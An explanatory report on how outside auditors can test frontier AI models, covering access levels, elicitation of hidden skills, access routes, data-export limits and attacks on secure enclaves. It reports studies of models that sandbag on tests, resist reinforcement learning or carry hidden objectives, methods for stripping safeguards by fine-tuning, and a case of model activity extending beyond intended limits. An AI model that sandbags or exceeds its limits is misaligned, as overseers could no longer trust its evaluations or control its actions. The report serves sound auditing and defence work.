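The measured trade-offs are less likely to carry over to frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tasks of Goyal and colleagues took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 weights, so the largest probe was over 200 times the size of the model it audited. An auditor's probe would be much smaller than a frontier model. The classifiers' first hidden layer had 32 units for the five inputs, so it may have preserved almost all the information in them. That could explain why the layer helped expose false reports, and the first layer of a large language model might be less useful.

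The success rates in AuditBench could be too high or too low as estimates for real audits. Planting a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that may make it easier to find than one that emerged gradually in training. But the agent was a small model that could write only 25,000 tokens per investigation, and a stronger auditor with more time would probably find more. Sheshadri and colleagues also don't know which of their training methods best imitates a future frontier model. Until someone does, an auditor can't conclude that a search for hidden behaviour was likely to succeed just because they had a high level of access.

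### Matching the access to the claim

Showing that a model can do something usually takes less access than showing that it can't. One working attack proves that a model can write attack code, but no number of failed attempts rules it out. Brundage and colleagues therefore give a narrow example of what an audit at their lowest level could conclude: in three weeks of testing through an API, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

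An auditor needs access to records, staff or working systems to check claims about the developer's conduct. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations so far have not included developers' live internal systems.

The table lists the minimum access that could support each kind of claim. Several rows are based on argument alone, because researchers have measured the effect of access for only a few of these claims.

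| Claim | Least access that could support it | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely fails on a defined kind of question | Black-box, with fresh or secret questions | Rare failures, and prompts that attackers search for |
| The model treats two groups alike on average | Black-box, with many queries | Unequal treatment within smaller groups |
| The model can do something dangerous | Black-box; one clear success is enough | How reliably it can do it |
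| The model can't do something dangerous, even with effort | A version without safeguards, plus fine-tuning | Whether the auditor tried the best methods |
| The safeguards withstand attack | Black-box, with filters that the auditor can switch off and test separately | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| The reported answers came from the agreed model | An attested enclave or a proof, without access to internals | Flaws in the enclave or the checking software |
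| The model's replies contain few lies | Activations from one layer, or many labelled transcripts | Kinds of lies missing from the examples |
| The model has no backdoor or hidden objective | White-box access and the training data | Whether current methods would find it |
| The training data excluded certain material | A search of the training data | Whether the developer supplied all of it |
| The developer follows its own safety rules | Records, staff and live internal systems | Deliberate concealment |

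## Can auditors fine-tune a model or read its internals without receiving the weights?

Auditors can do both if the work runs on a machine that keeps the weights and releases only agreed results. Tools for this work on open models. For proprietary models, developers have mostly offered narrower access, through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI is closing the service that let customers fine-tune some of its models.

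### Why prompting isn't enough

Testing a model with prompts gives only a lower bound on what it can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish the skills a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model possesses a skill if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, and prompts that supply the answer don't count as reasonable. An auditor who doesn't know such a prompt won't see the skill.

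A model's skills can stay hidden for several reasons. The auditor may have phrased the task badly, or the developer may have trained the model to refuse it. The developer may also have tried to remove dangerous knowledge through further training, called unlearning, which often only suppresses it. Or the model may be sandbagging, performing below its real ability on a test. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, and researchers worry that a capable model might learn to do it by itself.

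Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capabilities. The usual method is fine-tuning on correct worked examples, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls the most widely adopted way to recover hidden skills.

### Locking a skill and getting it back

Greenblatt and colleagues built models with a known hidden skill, so that they could measure how much of it came back. They trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. In the coding tests, for instance, a model with 7 billion weights learned to give the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The team then tried to restore the skill without using the password. If $s$ is the model's test score, the share of the gap that a method recovers is

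$$R=\frac{s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}}-s_{\text{locked}}}.$$

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training repeatedly on a single good example often closed most of the gap. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one type of problem also unlocked other types, including some that the team had locked with a different password.

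The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a weaker model had written them, the score stayed below its full level however many the team used. This could be a serious limitation for an auditor whose experts are worse at the task than the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of demonstrating them, also closed most of the gap, as long as the team had passable examples to start from. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since trained models that resist reinforcement learning, though worked examples quickly restored their skills.

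*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several methods on similar models. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning could restore hidden skills but steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, could not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

### Knowledge that comes back after unlearning

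Unlearning is a more realistic test than a password, because developers might use it to make a model safer. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and saved several versions of the model from each, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five methods that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or activations.

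The original model scored 70%. After unlearning, the best version from each method scored 24–32%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The most effective prompts raised these scores only to 27–39%, but changing the weights or activations raised them to 57–71% for seven of the eight methods. The eighth, TAR, reached only 36%, but its models had trouble writing fluent text, so it had damaged much more than the dangerous knowledge.

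The better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, it did at least as well as a set of undisclosed prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Each fine-tuning run used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps.

Some of the training texts were biology papers, so fine-tuning may have taught the models something new as well as restoring what they knew. But for six of the eight methods, one training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points, and 64 examples is very little material for learning a subject. A more important limitation is that all 65 models came from one small model. Che and colleagues present fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, based on how often it came out ahead. An attacker might still find a better method than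 the auditor did, so the estimate isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

### Restoring a skill is easier than proving it was hidden

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, staged a contest between two teams, with staff from the UK institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. The first team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The second team had to find those two. It had 160 person-hours to work with prompts, transcripts and probes of the activations, and then another 80 in which it could also train the models. The table gives its stated confidence that each model was sandbagging:

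| Model | What it really was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one set of hacking exercises | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, but trained to overuse double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, but trained to switch languages at times | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
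| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look bigger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

After the first phase, the second team wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. When the team was later able to train Cedar, a single correct answer written by Claude Opus was enough to raise its performance above the level that its password unlocked. The team didn't detect Oak because they ran out of time to train it on the hacking exercises. Oak's password was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools. When the researchers later trained Oak on one correct exercise, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

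But the password itself raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so $R$ was about 2.7. Training had done more than undo the sandbagging. It also raised honest Baobab's score by 10 points on a hard science test, and an untouched reference model's score by 10 points on some reasoning tasks. A jump after training is therefore weak evidence that anyone hid anything. An auditor who wants to know what a determined user could get out of the model can use the higher score whatever caused it, but one who wants to accuse a developer of deception would need more evidence.

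Examples from other tasks helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but Oak needed examples from the task under test. Training the models to stop refusing requests helped with neither. Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that unlocking one skill unlocks others therefore doesn't extend to a model that sandbags selectively, as Oak did. This creates a privacy problem for the auditor, because the training examples have to resemble the secret questions, and anyone who sees the examples learns a good deal about the test.

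Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that learned to sandbag on its own. Both of their sandbaggers were also versions of Llama-3.3-70B. For now, they recommend that developers train models on the test task as a precaution, even though this training can't reliably identify sandbaggers.

### Editing activations instead of weights

Le and colleagues argue that *The Elicitation Game* dismissed steering too early. They compare a model's average activations when it answers honestly and when it underperforms. The difference gives a direction $v$, scaled to length one. In selected layers, they then replace each activation vector $h$ with

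$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t^{*}v,$$

where $t^{*}$ is the position along $v$ that is typical of honest answers. Ordinary steering shifts every activation by a fixed amount, which may not be far enough. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the position along $v$ passed a threshold, then rose steeply.

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this method recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about the same as fine-tuning. It also worked on models that had learned through reinforcement learning to underperform whenever a prompt looked like a test. It was less reliable for programming, and it failed on models defended by circuit breaking, which diverts the activations again at every step.

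This method leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer could allow it by letting the auditor edit activations during a run. Finding $v$ is difficult, however. Two to five matched pairs of honest and underperforming runs were enough, but in most of the experiments the researchers produced the honest runs by using the password or removing the cue that triggered underperformance, and a real auditor wouldn't know either. The auditor might instead supply a few correct answers, but that again requires good examples. A direction that worked for one type of sandbagging also failed on others.

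### How much heavy training adds

The experiments so far used little training because they were meant to restore something the models already had. An attacker with money could also try to add new skills. OpenAI examined this before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, since anyone could then retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

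A first round of training brought refusals close to zero without hurting general ability. The released model had scored zero on one written test about biological threats because it refused to answer, and the retrained model beat the human experts' score. Further training in biology raised scores on several other tests. The resulting model still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, but about the same on average in tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Gains in hacking were within the margin of error, and no version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the retrained models fell short of its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

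Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to better use of web search. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results there. These findings suggest that an auditor could learn a lot from a version without refusals, before any specialised training. The evidence covers only one model and comes from the company that was deciding whether to release it, though outsiders can repeat the experiment because the weights are public.

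### Five ways to give access

A developer that wants to help an auditor without handing over the weights has roughly five options:

| Route | What the auditor controls | What the developer can see | What the auditor can take away | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning API | Training examples and a few settings | Examples, prompts and answers | Answers | OpenAI, for some older models |
| Version without refusals | Prompts | Prompts and answers | Answers the public model would refuse | OpenAI, for the UK institute and outside experts |
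| Training in an enclave | Examples, training code and test | Only the agreed result | Only the agreed result | Neither of OpenMined's enclave pilots included training |
| Code sent to a remote model | Which internals to read or change | Code and prompts, unless the model runs in an enclave | The values that the code saves | Research on open models |
| Work on the developer's premises | Whatever the agreement allows | Potentially everything | Approved notes, and what people remember | OpenAI, for an incident investigation |

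**A fine-tuning API** is the simplest option. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the ordinary API. This has been enough for some safety research, such as a 2023 study, cited by Che and colleagues, that removed GPT-3.5's safeguards with as few as ten examples. But the developer receives the examples in readable form, which is the privacy problem that Oak exposed. The developer also chooses the training method and which models can be fine-tuned.

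OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations*, it closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that the only models still available were versions of GPT-4.1, for training on worked examples, and o4-mini, for reinforcement learning. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for retirement in October. An auditor who wanted to fine-tune the company's best models would need a separate agreement.

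**Versions without refusal training**, which developers call "helpful-only" models, are the route with the best record of use. OpenAI says it gave the UK AI Security Institute such versions, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, to test ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological misuse. OpenAI also invited a panel of outside subject experts to try a helpful-only model. The institute has credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

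Access like this depends on the developer's goodwill. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that, for the first time, the UK institute had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. A British government spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

A helpful-only model answers questions that the public version would refuse, but it may still underperform on them. In the UK contest, training against refusals had no effect on either sandbagging model. The auditor also has to trust that the developer removed the refusals fully and without reducing the model's ability. Helpful-only models are also riskier to test. OpenAI (2026) reported that during recent hacking tests, some of which use lowered safeguards, two outside partners had found model activity extending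 beyond the intended limits. An enclave with no outgoing connections would block one way for this to happen, but it would also rule out tests that need the internet.

**Training inside an enclave** would protect both sides best. The developer would load the weights, and the auditor would load its examples, training code and test questions. The enclave would test the model, fine-tune it, test it again, release both scores and erase the altered model. Neither side would see the other's material, and nobody would receive a dangerous version of the model.

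Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to fine-tune a large model entirely inside an enclave, because training needs much more memory than running the model. Their system, AFTUNE, trains outside the enclave on data that the provider can read, so it wouldn't keep an auditor's examples secret.

Their objection is right for the largest models, but it depends on the method. A common way to train keeps about 16 bytes for every weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy and the running averages that guide each step. A model with 70 billion weights would need

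$$70\times10^{9}\times16\ \text{bytes}=1{,}120\ \text{GB},$$

plus space for activations. That could fit into the roughly 1,460 gigabytes of the eight protected B200 GPUs that Asad and Grunseid tested.

Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights adjusted while the original ones stay fixed, needs far less memory. A large adapter on the same model needs about 143 gigabytes before activations, so a single B200 could hold it if the examples were short. In Che and colleagues' experiments, adapters did best on some models and full fine-tuning on others, so a careful auditor would want to try both. Heavy training like OpenAI's on gpt-oss is less suited to an enclave. Part of it taught the model to search the web, which isn't possible in an enclave without outside connections, and it relied on training software and expertise that few auditors have.

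**Remote code** lets an auditor work with a model's internals while the model stays on someone else's computers. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a programming library and a public service that do this for open models. The researcher writes a block of ordinary-looking code, for example to change the output of layer 40 and record how the answer changes. The library defers execution until the block ends, then turns the code into a graph of the requested steps and sends the graph to the remote service. The service divides the model among several GPUs, runs it with the requested changes, and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

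In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues suggested building NNsight into their system so that an auditor could propose a test without seeing the whole architecture. The auditor's code needs names for the parts of the model it refers to, but the developer could supply neutral ones, such as "block 40 output", and hide the rest of the design.

The approach currently protects the model but not the auditor's method, because whoever runs the service can read the prompts and the graph. Running the service inside an enclave would prevent this, and McCann-Sayles and Verma's test on GLM-5.1 has shown that software can capture a large model's activations inside one. The developer also has to restrict what a graph may save, because a request for a layer's weights could look much like a request for its output.

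The same arrangement works for gradients. An auditor could run a program in the enclave that uses gradients to search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and take away only the prompts that worked. The gradients would stay in the enclave. A full set, with one value for each weight, is as large as the model.

**Work on the developer's premises** needs no new technology. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. With the developer's consent, the auditors could train the model, read its activations and question the engineers who built it. But they would be using the developer's machines, and the developer could log everything they did, so their test questions would have little protection. On-site work is also slow, and the agreement may exclude the model itself. Goyal and colleagues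 describe an incident investigation in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

### How much data may leave

All of these routes except the last depend on controlling outputs. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of security risk from outside access, including model theft and capability reconstruction, in which someone rebuilds a model's abilities without taking the weights.

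A model built like the 70-billion-weight version of Llama, for example, has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers. Its weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes.

An adapter leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a matrix $W$ that turns $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers into $d_{\text{out}}$, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ weights. At rank 16, the adapter for an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 262,144 weights, compared with 67 million in the matrix itself. The adapters for the seven matrices in each layer have about 2.6 million weights in total, and those for all 80 layers have 207 million, which take up 0.4 gigabytes.

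Activations are much bulkier. One layer produces 8,192 numbers for every token, so a million tokens give

$$10^{6}\times 8{,}192\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 16\ \text{GB}.$$

A probe can reduce these numbers to one. The simplest kind multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a list of learned numbers $w$ and adds a constant:

$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+b.$$

The auditor could send a trained probe of about 16 kilobytes to the environment where the model runs, or send labelled examples and train the probe there. Either way, only the probe's scores need to leave that environment.

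| What leaves the machine | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations from all 80 layers, one million tokens | 1,300 GB |
| All the weights | 140 GB |
| All the weights, compressed to 4 bits each | 35 GB |
| Activations from one layer, one million tokens | 16 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 0.4 GB |
| One probe score per token, one million tokens | 4 MB |
| One probe score per 500-token answer, 2,000 answers | 8 KB |

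A developer who allows exports of 16 gigabytes has to be sure that they contain activations, because the auditor's code could secretly pack compressed weights into the files instead and extract the whole model in three exports. With a limit of 4 megabytes, that would take almost 9,000 exports. The limit still applies if the developer misses something when reviewing the code by hand, so it is a useful backstop.

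Genuine activations can also reveal parts of the model, because they are computed with the secret weights. Someone who collects enough activations and the inputs that produced them can work out some of what the developer wants to keep secret. Detailed token probabilities carry the same risk to a lesser degree. Averaging over many tokens, rounding, and releasing a score instead of the underlying numbers all reduce what an outsider can infer.

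The enclave should erase the adapter after the test. The adapter is small enough to pass many size limits, but the auditor does not need to take it away. Although it does nothing without the original weights, an adapter that removed the safeguards would be useful to a thief if those weights ever leaked.

Size limits protect much less against capability reconstruction. A rival could train its own model on a strong model's answers, and a million tokens of English text take up only about 4 megabytes, the same as a million probe scores. The developer therefore needs to limit the number of full answers that leave the enclave as well as their size, or have the enclave grade the answers and release only the totals. Size limits also don't protect small facts, such as the number of layers, which fit within any practical limit.

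## How far can the parties trust the enclave itself?

To trust an enclave to keep an audit private, both sides have to assume that the host (the company that runs the computer) doesn't collude with the chip maker or tamper with the hardware. In late 2025, researchers defeated Intel's and AMD's enclaves using physical access to a server and less than \$1,000 of equipment. An enclave still prevents accidental leaks and stops most dishonest employees, but neither side should rely on one alone against a determined host or a hostile state.

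### What the parties assume

If the chip maker certified a false signing key for the host, the host could produce valid reports for an ordinary, unprotected computer. Trask and colleagues therefore assume that the chip maker and the host won't work together against the enclave's users.

The second assumption comes from the chip makers. Intel (2026) says in a technical paper on memory protection that its server chips should keep data secret from hostile software and stop that software from altering the data or putting back an old copy. Against physical attacks, Intel describes the secrecy as partial and offers no protection against someone putting back an old copy.

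The secrecy is partial because the chips encrypt memory deterministically. If $P$ is a piece of data, $a$ is its address and $k$ is the key, the encrypted value is

$$C = E_k(a, P).$$

As long as the key stays the same, encrypting the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext $C$. A thief who removes the memory chips sees each encrypted value once and learns little, but someone who watches the memory in use can recognise repeated values and work out what some of them stand for. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they protected at most 512 megabytes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poster: TEE.fail* that server enclaves protect up to a terabyte.

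### Three cheap attacks

Two research groups published three physical attacks in the autumn of 2025. All three use a small device that sits between the processor and its memory.

The first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven says their device cost less than 50 euros and extracted data from both Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The attack leaves no trace. The university said an attacker could get access through data centre maintenance staff or government surveillance.

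Chuang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on WireTap, then developed TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5, the newer type of memory. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for under \$1,000, although earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about \$170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign false reports for TDX, the technology used in the Gemini test. They also took keys from a program running in an enclave on AMD's Zen 5 server chips, which have a feature meant to prevent earlier attacks of this kind.

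TEE.fail undermined NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU. The CPU enclave is supposed to check the GPU. By forging the enclave's report, the team could present an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own and pass the check while running GPU work without protection.

The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, according to a news report that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A passing visitor wouldn't have that control, but the server's host has both that and physical access.

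### Why one leaked key matters

An auditor's software normally accepts a report from any genuine chip of the right type, so an attacker can buy a server, extract its key in private and use the key to sign reports for other machines. The attacker then only has to get the auditor or the developer to connect to the wrong computer, which is easy for a host that controls the network. None of this requires entering the data centre where the audit is meant to take place.

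The leaked key can't decrypt other enclaves' memory, because each enclave encrypts its memory with a separate key, so an audit that really ran on an untouched machine stays private. But once people know that a key has leaked, they can't tell which public audit certificates signed with it are genuine, except those that a public log recorded before the leak. The chip maker can revoke a key that it knows to be compromised, but if the attack leaves no trace, it may never find out.

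### The chip makers' reply

AMD and Intel both replied that physical attacks are outside the scope of their enclaves' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to the company's existing position on the two earlier attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the memory encryption in existing chips, so the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

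Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. The makers had published these limits beforehand, so they didn't break a promise, but Schneier is right about what customers expect. A customer who uses an enclave because they don't trust the host gains much less if the protection depends on the host not tampering with the hardware.

In December 2025 AMD began to release updates for a different flaw, which could let an attacker with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an extra precaution, because the flaw was also out of scope. Intel's 2026 paper suggests that programs mix fresh random values into sensitive data every time they write it, which makes repeats harder to recognise but takes more memory. The larger change is that many users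 now want to check where an enclave is, as well as what it runs.

### Attacks through software

A host may not need physical access to break into an enclave. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes a review of TDX by Google and Intel. The review found one flaw that let the host's control program take over an enclave completely, and four that leaked private memory from the firmware that manages enclaves. It focused on new features, such as moving a running enclave to another machine, which had helped add almost 35,000 lines of code to that firmware. Intel fixed all five flaws, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

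The review is good evidence that the companies look for flaws and repair them. It also means Google, a host, knew how to break into its customers' enclaves before those customers knew it was possible. The team did the work in mid-2025 and published it in February 2026. An auditor can reject firmware with known flaws, but can't reject a version for a flaw known only to the host and the chip maker.

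AMD's chips had a comparable problem. A 2026 attack called Fabricked let a malicious host read and change an enclave's memory and forge its attestation reports without physical access. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

Timing leaks are harder to repair, because they come from features that make processors fast. The host can't read an enclave's memory, but it can observe which parts the enclave uses and when. A language model begins by looking up pieces of the prompt in a table, and which entries it uses depends on the words. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed in *TDXRay* that a host could use these patterns to infer the prompts given to a Llama model on Intel TDX. *OTRO* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that the reconstructed text was over 90% similar to the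 original across several families of models.

This finding is serious for auditors because their prompts are what they most want to hide. The attack threatens the weights less, because a program usually reads them in the same order whatever their values.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak if it follows Intel's guidelines. For example, the software can read the table in a pattern that doesn't depend on the prompt, as *OTRO* does. In an audit, however, the developer usually supplies the code that would need this protection. If the developer is also the host, the auditor depends on the developer to close a leak that could benefit only the developer. Trask and colleagues don't mention any such protection in the Gemini test.

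GPUs have had less scrutiny. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's design encrypts the main data passing between the CPU and GPU but leaves some accompanying information readable, such as details of the message queues. They still consider the design a major step forward.

### What remained exposed in the Gemini test

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation, so the assumption that it wouldn't collude with Intel or NVIDIA was much less useful to the auditors. A dishonest Google wouldn't have needed the chipmakers' help, because its own service could have approved a false report. It could also have exploited code that outsiders couldn't inspect, monitored memory access patterns, or attached a device to the server.

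Nothing suggests that Google did any of this, and it had little reason to. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. If $B$ is the benefit of an attack, $q$ the chance of exposure and $L$ the resulting loss, the attack isn't worthwhile when

$$B < qL.$$

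$L$ would be very large for Google, because it sells enclaves to businesses that need to trust them. A few safety prompts for a small, year-old model are worth little by comparison. The argument is weaker for an attack that leaves no trace, since $q$ is then small and depends mainly on whether an employee would speak out. It would also be weaker for a test that decided whether a company could release its best model.

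Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", but Google had an interest in the outcome because its own model was under test.

The weights faced almost no new danger, because they stayed in Google's data centre and the auditors couldn't touch the machine.

### Choosing a host

Changing the host shifts the risk from one side to the other:

| Who runs the machine | Risk to the questions | Risk to the weights |
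|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer attacks its own machine | Little beyond the existing risk |
| Auditor | Little beyond the existing risk | The auditor, or someone who breaks into its premises, attacks the machine |
| Independent cloud company | The host attacks the machine, alone or with the developer | The host attacks the machine, alone or with the auditor |

A developer or auditor that hosts the enclave in a building it owns has much more power over it than one that rents a machine in someone else's data centre. Trask and colleagues' point that the hosting side can do nothing special except switch the enclave off is true of the renter.

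An independent host removes the worst conflict of interest for the auditor, but it requires more trust from the developer. A frontier model's weights are worth far more to a thief than a set of test questions, so $B$ is larger for an attack on the weights. Many large cloud companies also develop their own models, so they are poor candidates to hold a rival's weights. A developer might reasonably accept an independent host for a small model but insist on its own data centre for its best one.

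Trust in the enclave also depends on who makes its chips. Google and Apple have both described enclaves that include AI chips of their own design, according to Gloria Z. If a developer tested its model on its own chips in its own cloud, it would be both the host and the chip maker, so assuming that the two don't collude would not protect the auditor.

### Checking the report and the location

The easiest way to improve the Gemini arrangement would be for the auditor to verify the chip makers' signatures on its own computer, as the general design already calls for. Having an outside company do this helps only if it is independent of the host. In the 2024 rehearsal, Microsoft ran both the cloud and one of the checking services, so it was vouching for its own machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, calls Microsoft's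 service "a proprietary black box" because users have to accept its signature instead of checking the hardware's.

Checking the processor's location would make a leaked key less useful. The certificate that comes with a TDX report contains a number unique to the processor. According to Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, Google now has a public registry where anyone can look up whether a processor belongs to Google. A key extracted from a server in someone's garage would fail this check. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* reports that Intel has announced a similar scheme, called Platform Ownership Endorsement.

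Rezabek and colleagues, several of whom work at Flashbots, propose a stronger check that links the enclave's report to a second report from a separate security chip, which the cloud company certifies. The link stops an attacker from combining genuine reports from different machines. A stricter form also covers the host's control program, so users could confirm that it is a version they accept. The team built a prototype for Intel TDX on Google's cloud. AMD's enclaves can't yet support the check because they don't record enough about the software that loads after the enclave starts.

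All these checks show that a machine belongs to a particular company, which helps an auditor who trusts that company but fears impostors. Rezabek and colleagues assume that users trust the data centre, so the checks do not help an auditor who distrusts the company itself.

An audit has an advantage here over a public service because it may need only one machine for a few days. The two sides could agree on a specific processor in advance and refuse attestation reports from any other. Chuang and colleagues mention lists of approved processors as an even stricter option than checking the location. Representatives of both sides could also inspect the server, seal it and watch it until the test ends. They would have to watch it continuously, because TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to the report that Schneier quotes. Guards and seals wouldn't stop timing leaks or attacks through the host's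 software.

### Using more than one vendor

Running the same audit on chips from two makers can make its result harder to forge. If the developer and the public accept a score only when an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave both report it, one leaked key isn't enough to forge a score. But a second vendor doesn't help secrecy, because it adds another enclave that could leak.

The two vendors' chips also share weaknesses, as TEE.fail showed by defeating both with the same equipment. If both machines use NVIDIA GPUs, the audit still depends on NVIDIA for most of the computation. Multi-party computation would avoid the problem but is too slow for most audits.

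### Can outsiders inspect the chip?

Even a perfect attestation report depends on a chip that outsiders can't fully examine. Swidowski and colleagues at Google had Intel's help and much of its source code, but they could not get the source of MCHECK, the program that checks whether the processor's memory is set up safely. They describe MCHECK as undocumented, closed and complex. An outside auditor is unlikely to get its source either.

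Gloria Z considers trusting the enclave itself the biggest problem with enclaves, and thinks the keys are the hardest part of it. Users have to trust the maker to create the keys safely, keep no copies and refuse any government that asks for them. Requiring signatures from several independent parties would spread that trust. Another approach derives the key from tiny physical variations in each chip, so the maker never has to choose it.

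Several projects, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish designs for security chips, and some of these designs are already in commercial products. Publication lets experts look for mistakes and hidden features. But it doesn't show that a factory built a particular chip to the published design, and manufacturing is still largely closed to outsiders.

FlexHEG, the proposal by Petrie and colleagues to put AI chips in tamper-proof cases, is meant to address both physical attacks and secret designs. The case would hold all of the chip's memory, which would protect the connection between chip and memory that the 2025 attacks exploited. If anyone tried to open the case, it would erase the secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip. The whole design would be open to inspection, and the countries or companies relying on it would monitor its supply chain.

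Petrie and colleagues list private evaluations of AI models among the uses of their proposed design, which they want to withstand attacks by states. Several technical problems are unsolved, so an auditor can't use it yet, but the proposal gives a good idea of how much would have to change before two hostile governments could share an enclave.

### An enclave or a contract

Even a flawed enclave is a large improvement on the usual alternative, a contract such as a zero-retention agreement. Under a contract alone, one wrong setting can save the questions in a log, and the log can accidentally end up in training data. Getting the questions out of an enclave takes a deliberate attack and some skill, and usually breaches a contract as well.

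The amount of protection depends on who is trying to get the questions:

| Threat to the questions | Contract alone | Enclave on the developer's machines | Enclave on an independent host's machines, with the auditor checking the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless staff or a misconfigured log | Weak | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Dishonest employee of the developer | Weak | Mostly sufficient, unless the employee can control the host's software or reach the server | Mostly sufficient |
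| Developer that decides to cheat | Fear of exposure only | Mainly fear of exposure | Strong, unless the host helps or the developer's code leaks |
| Hostile state | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |

The enclave helps most with the first row, which probably covers most of the contamination that worries auditors. In the second row, the result depends on the employee's job. A researcher on the model team who wants a better score can't read the questions. An engineer who controls the host's software might exploit timing leaks or an unpatched flaw, and could attack the hardware with a technician's help.

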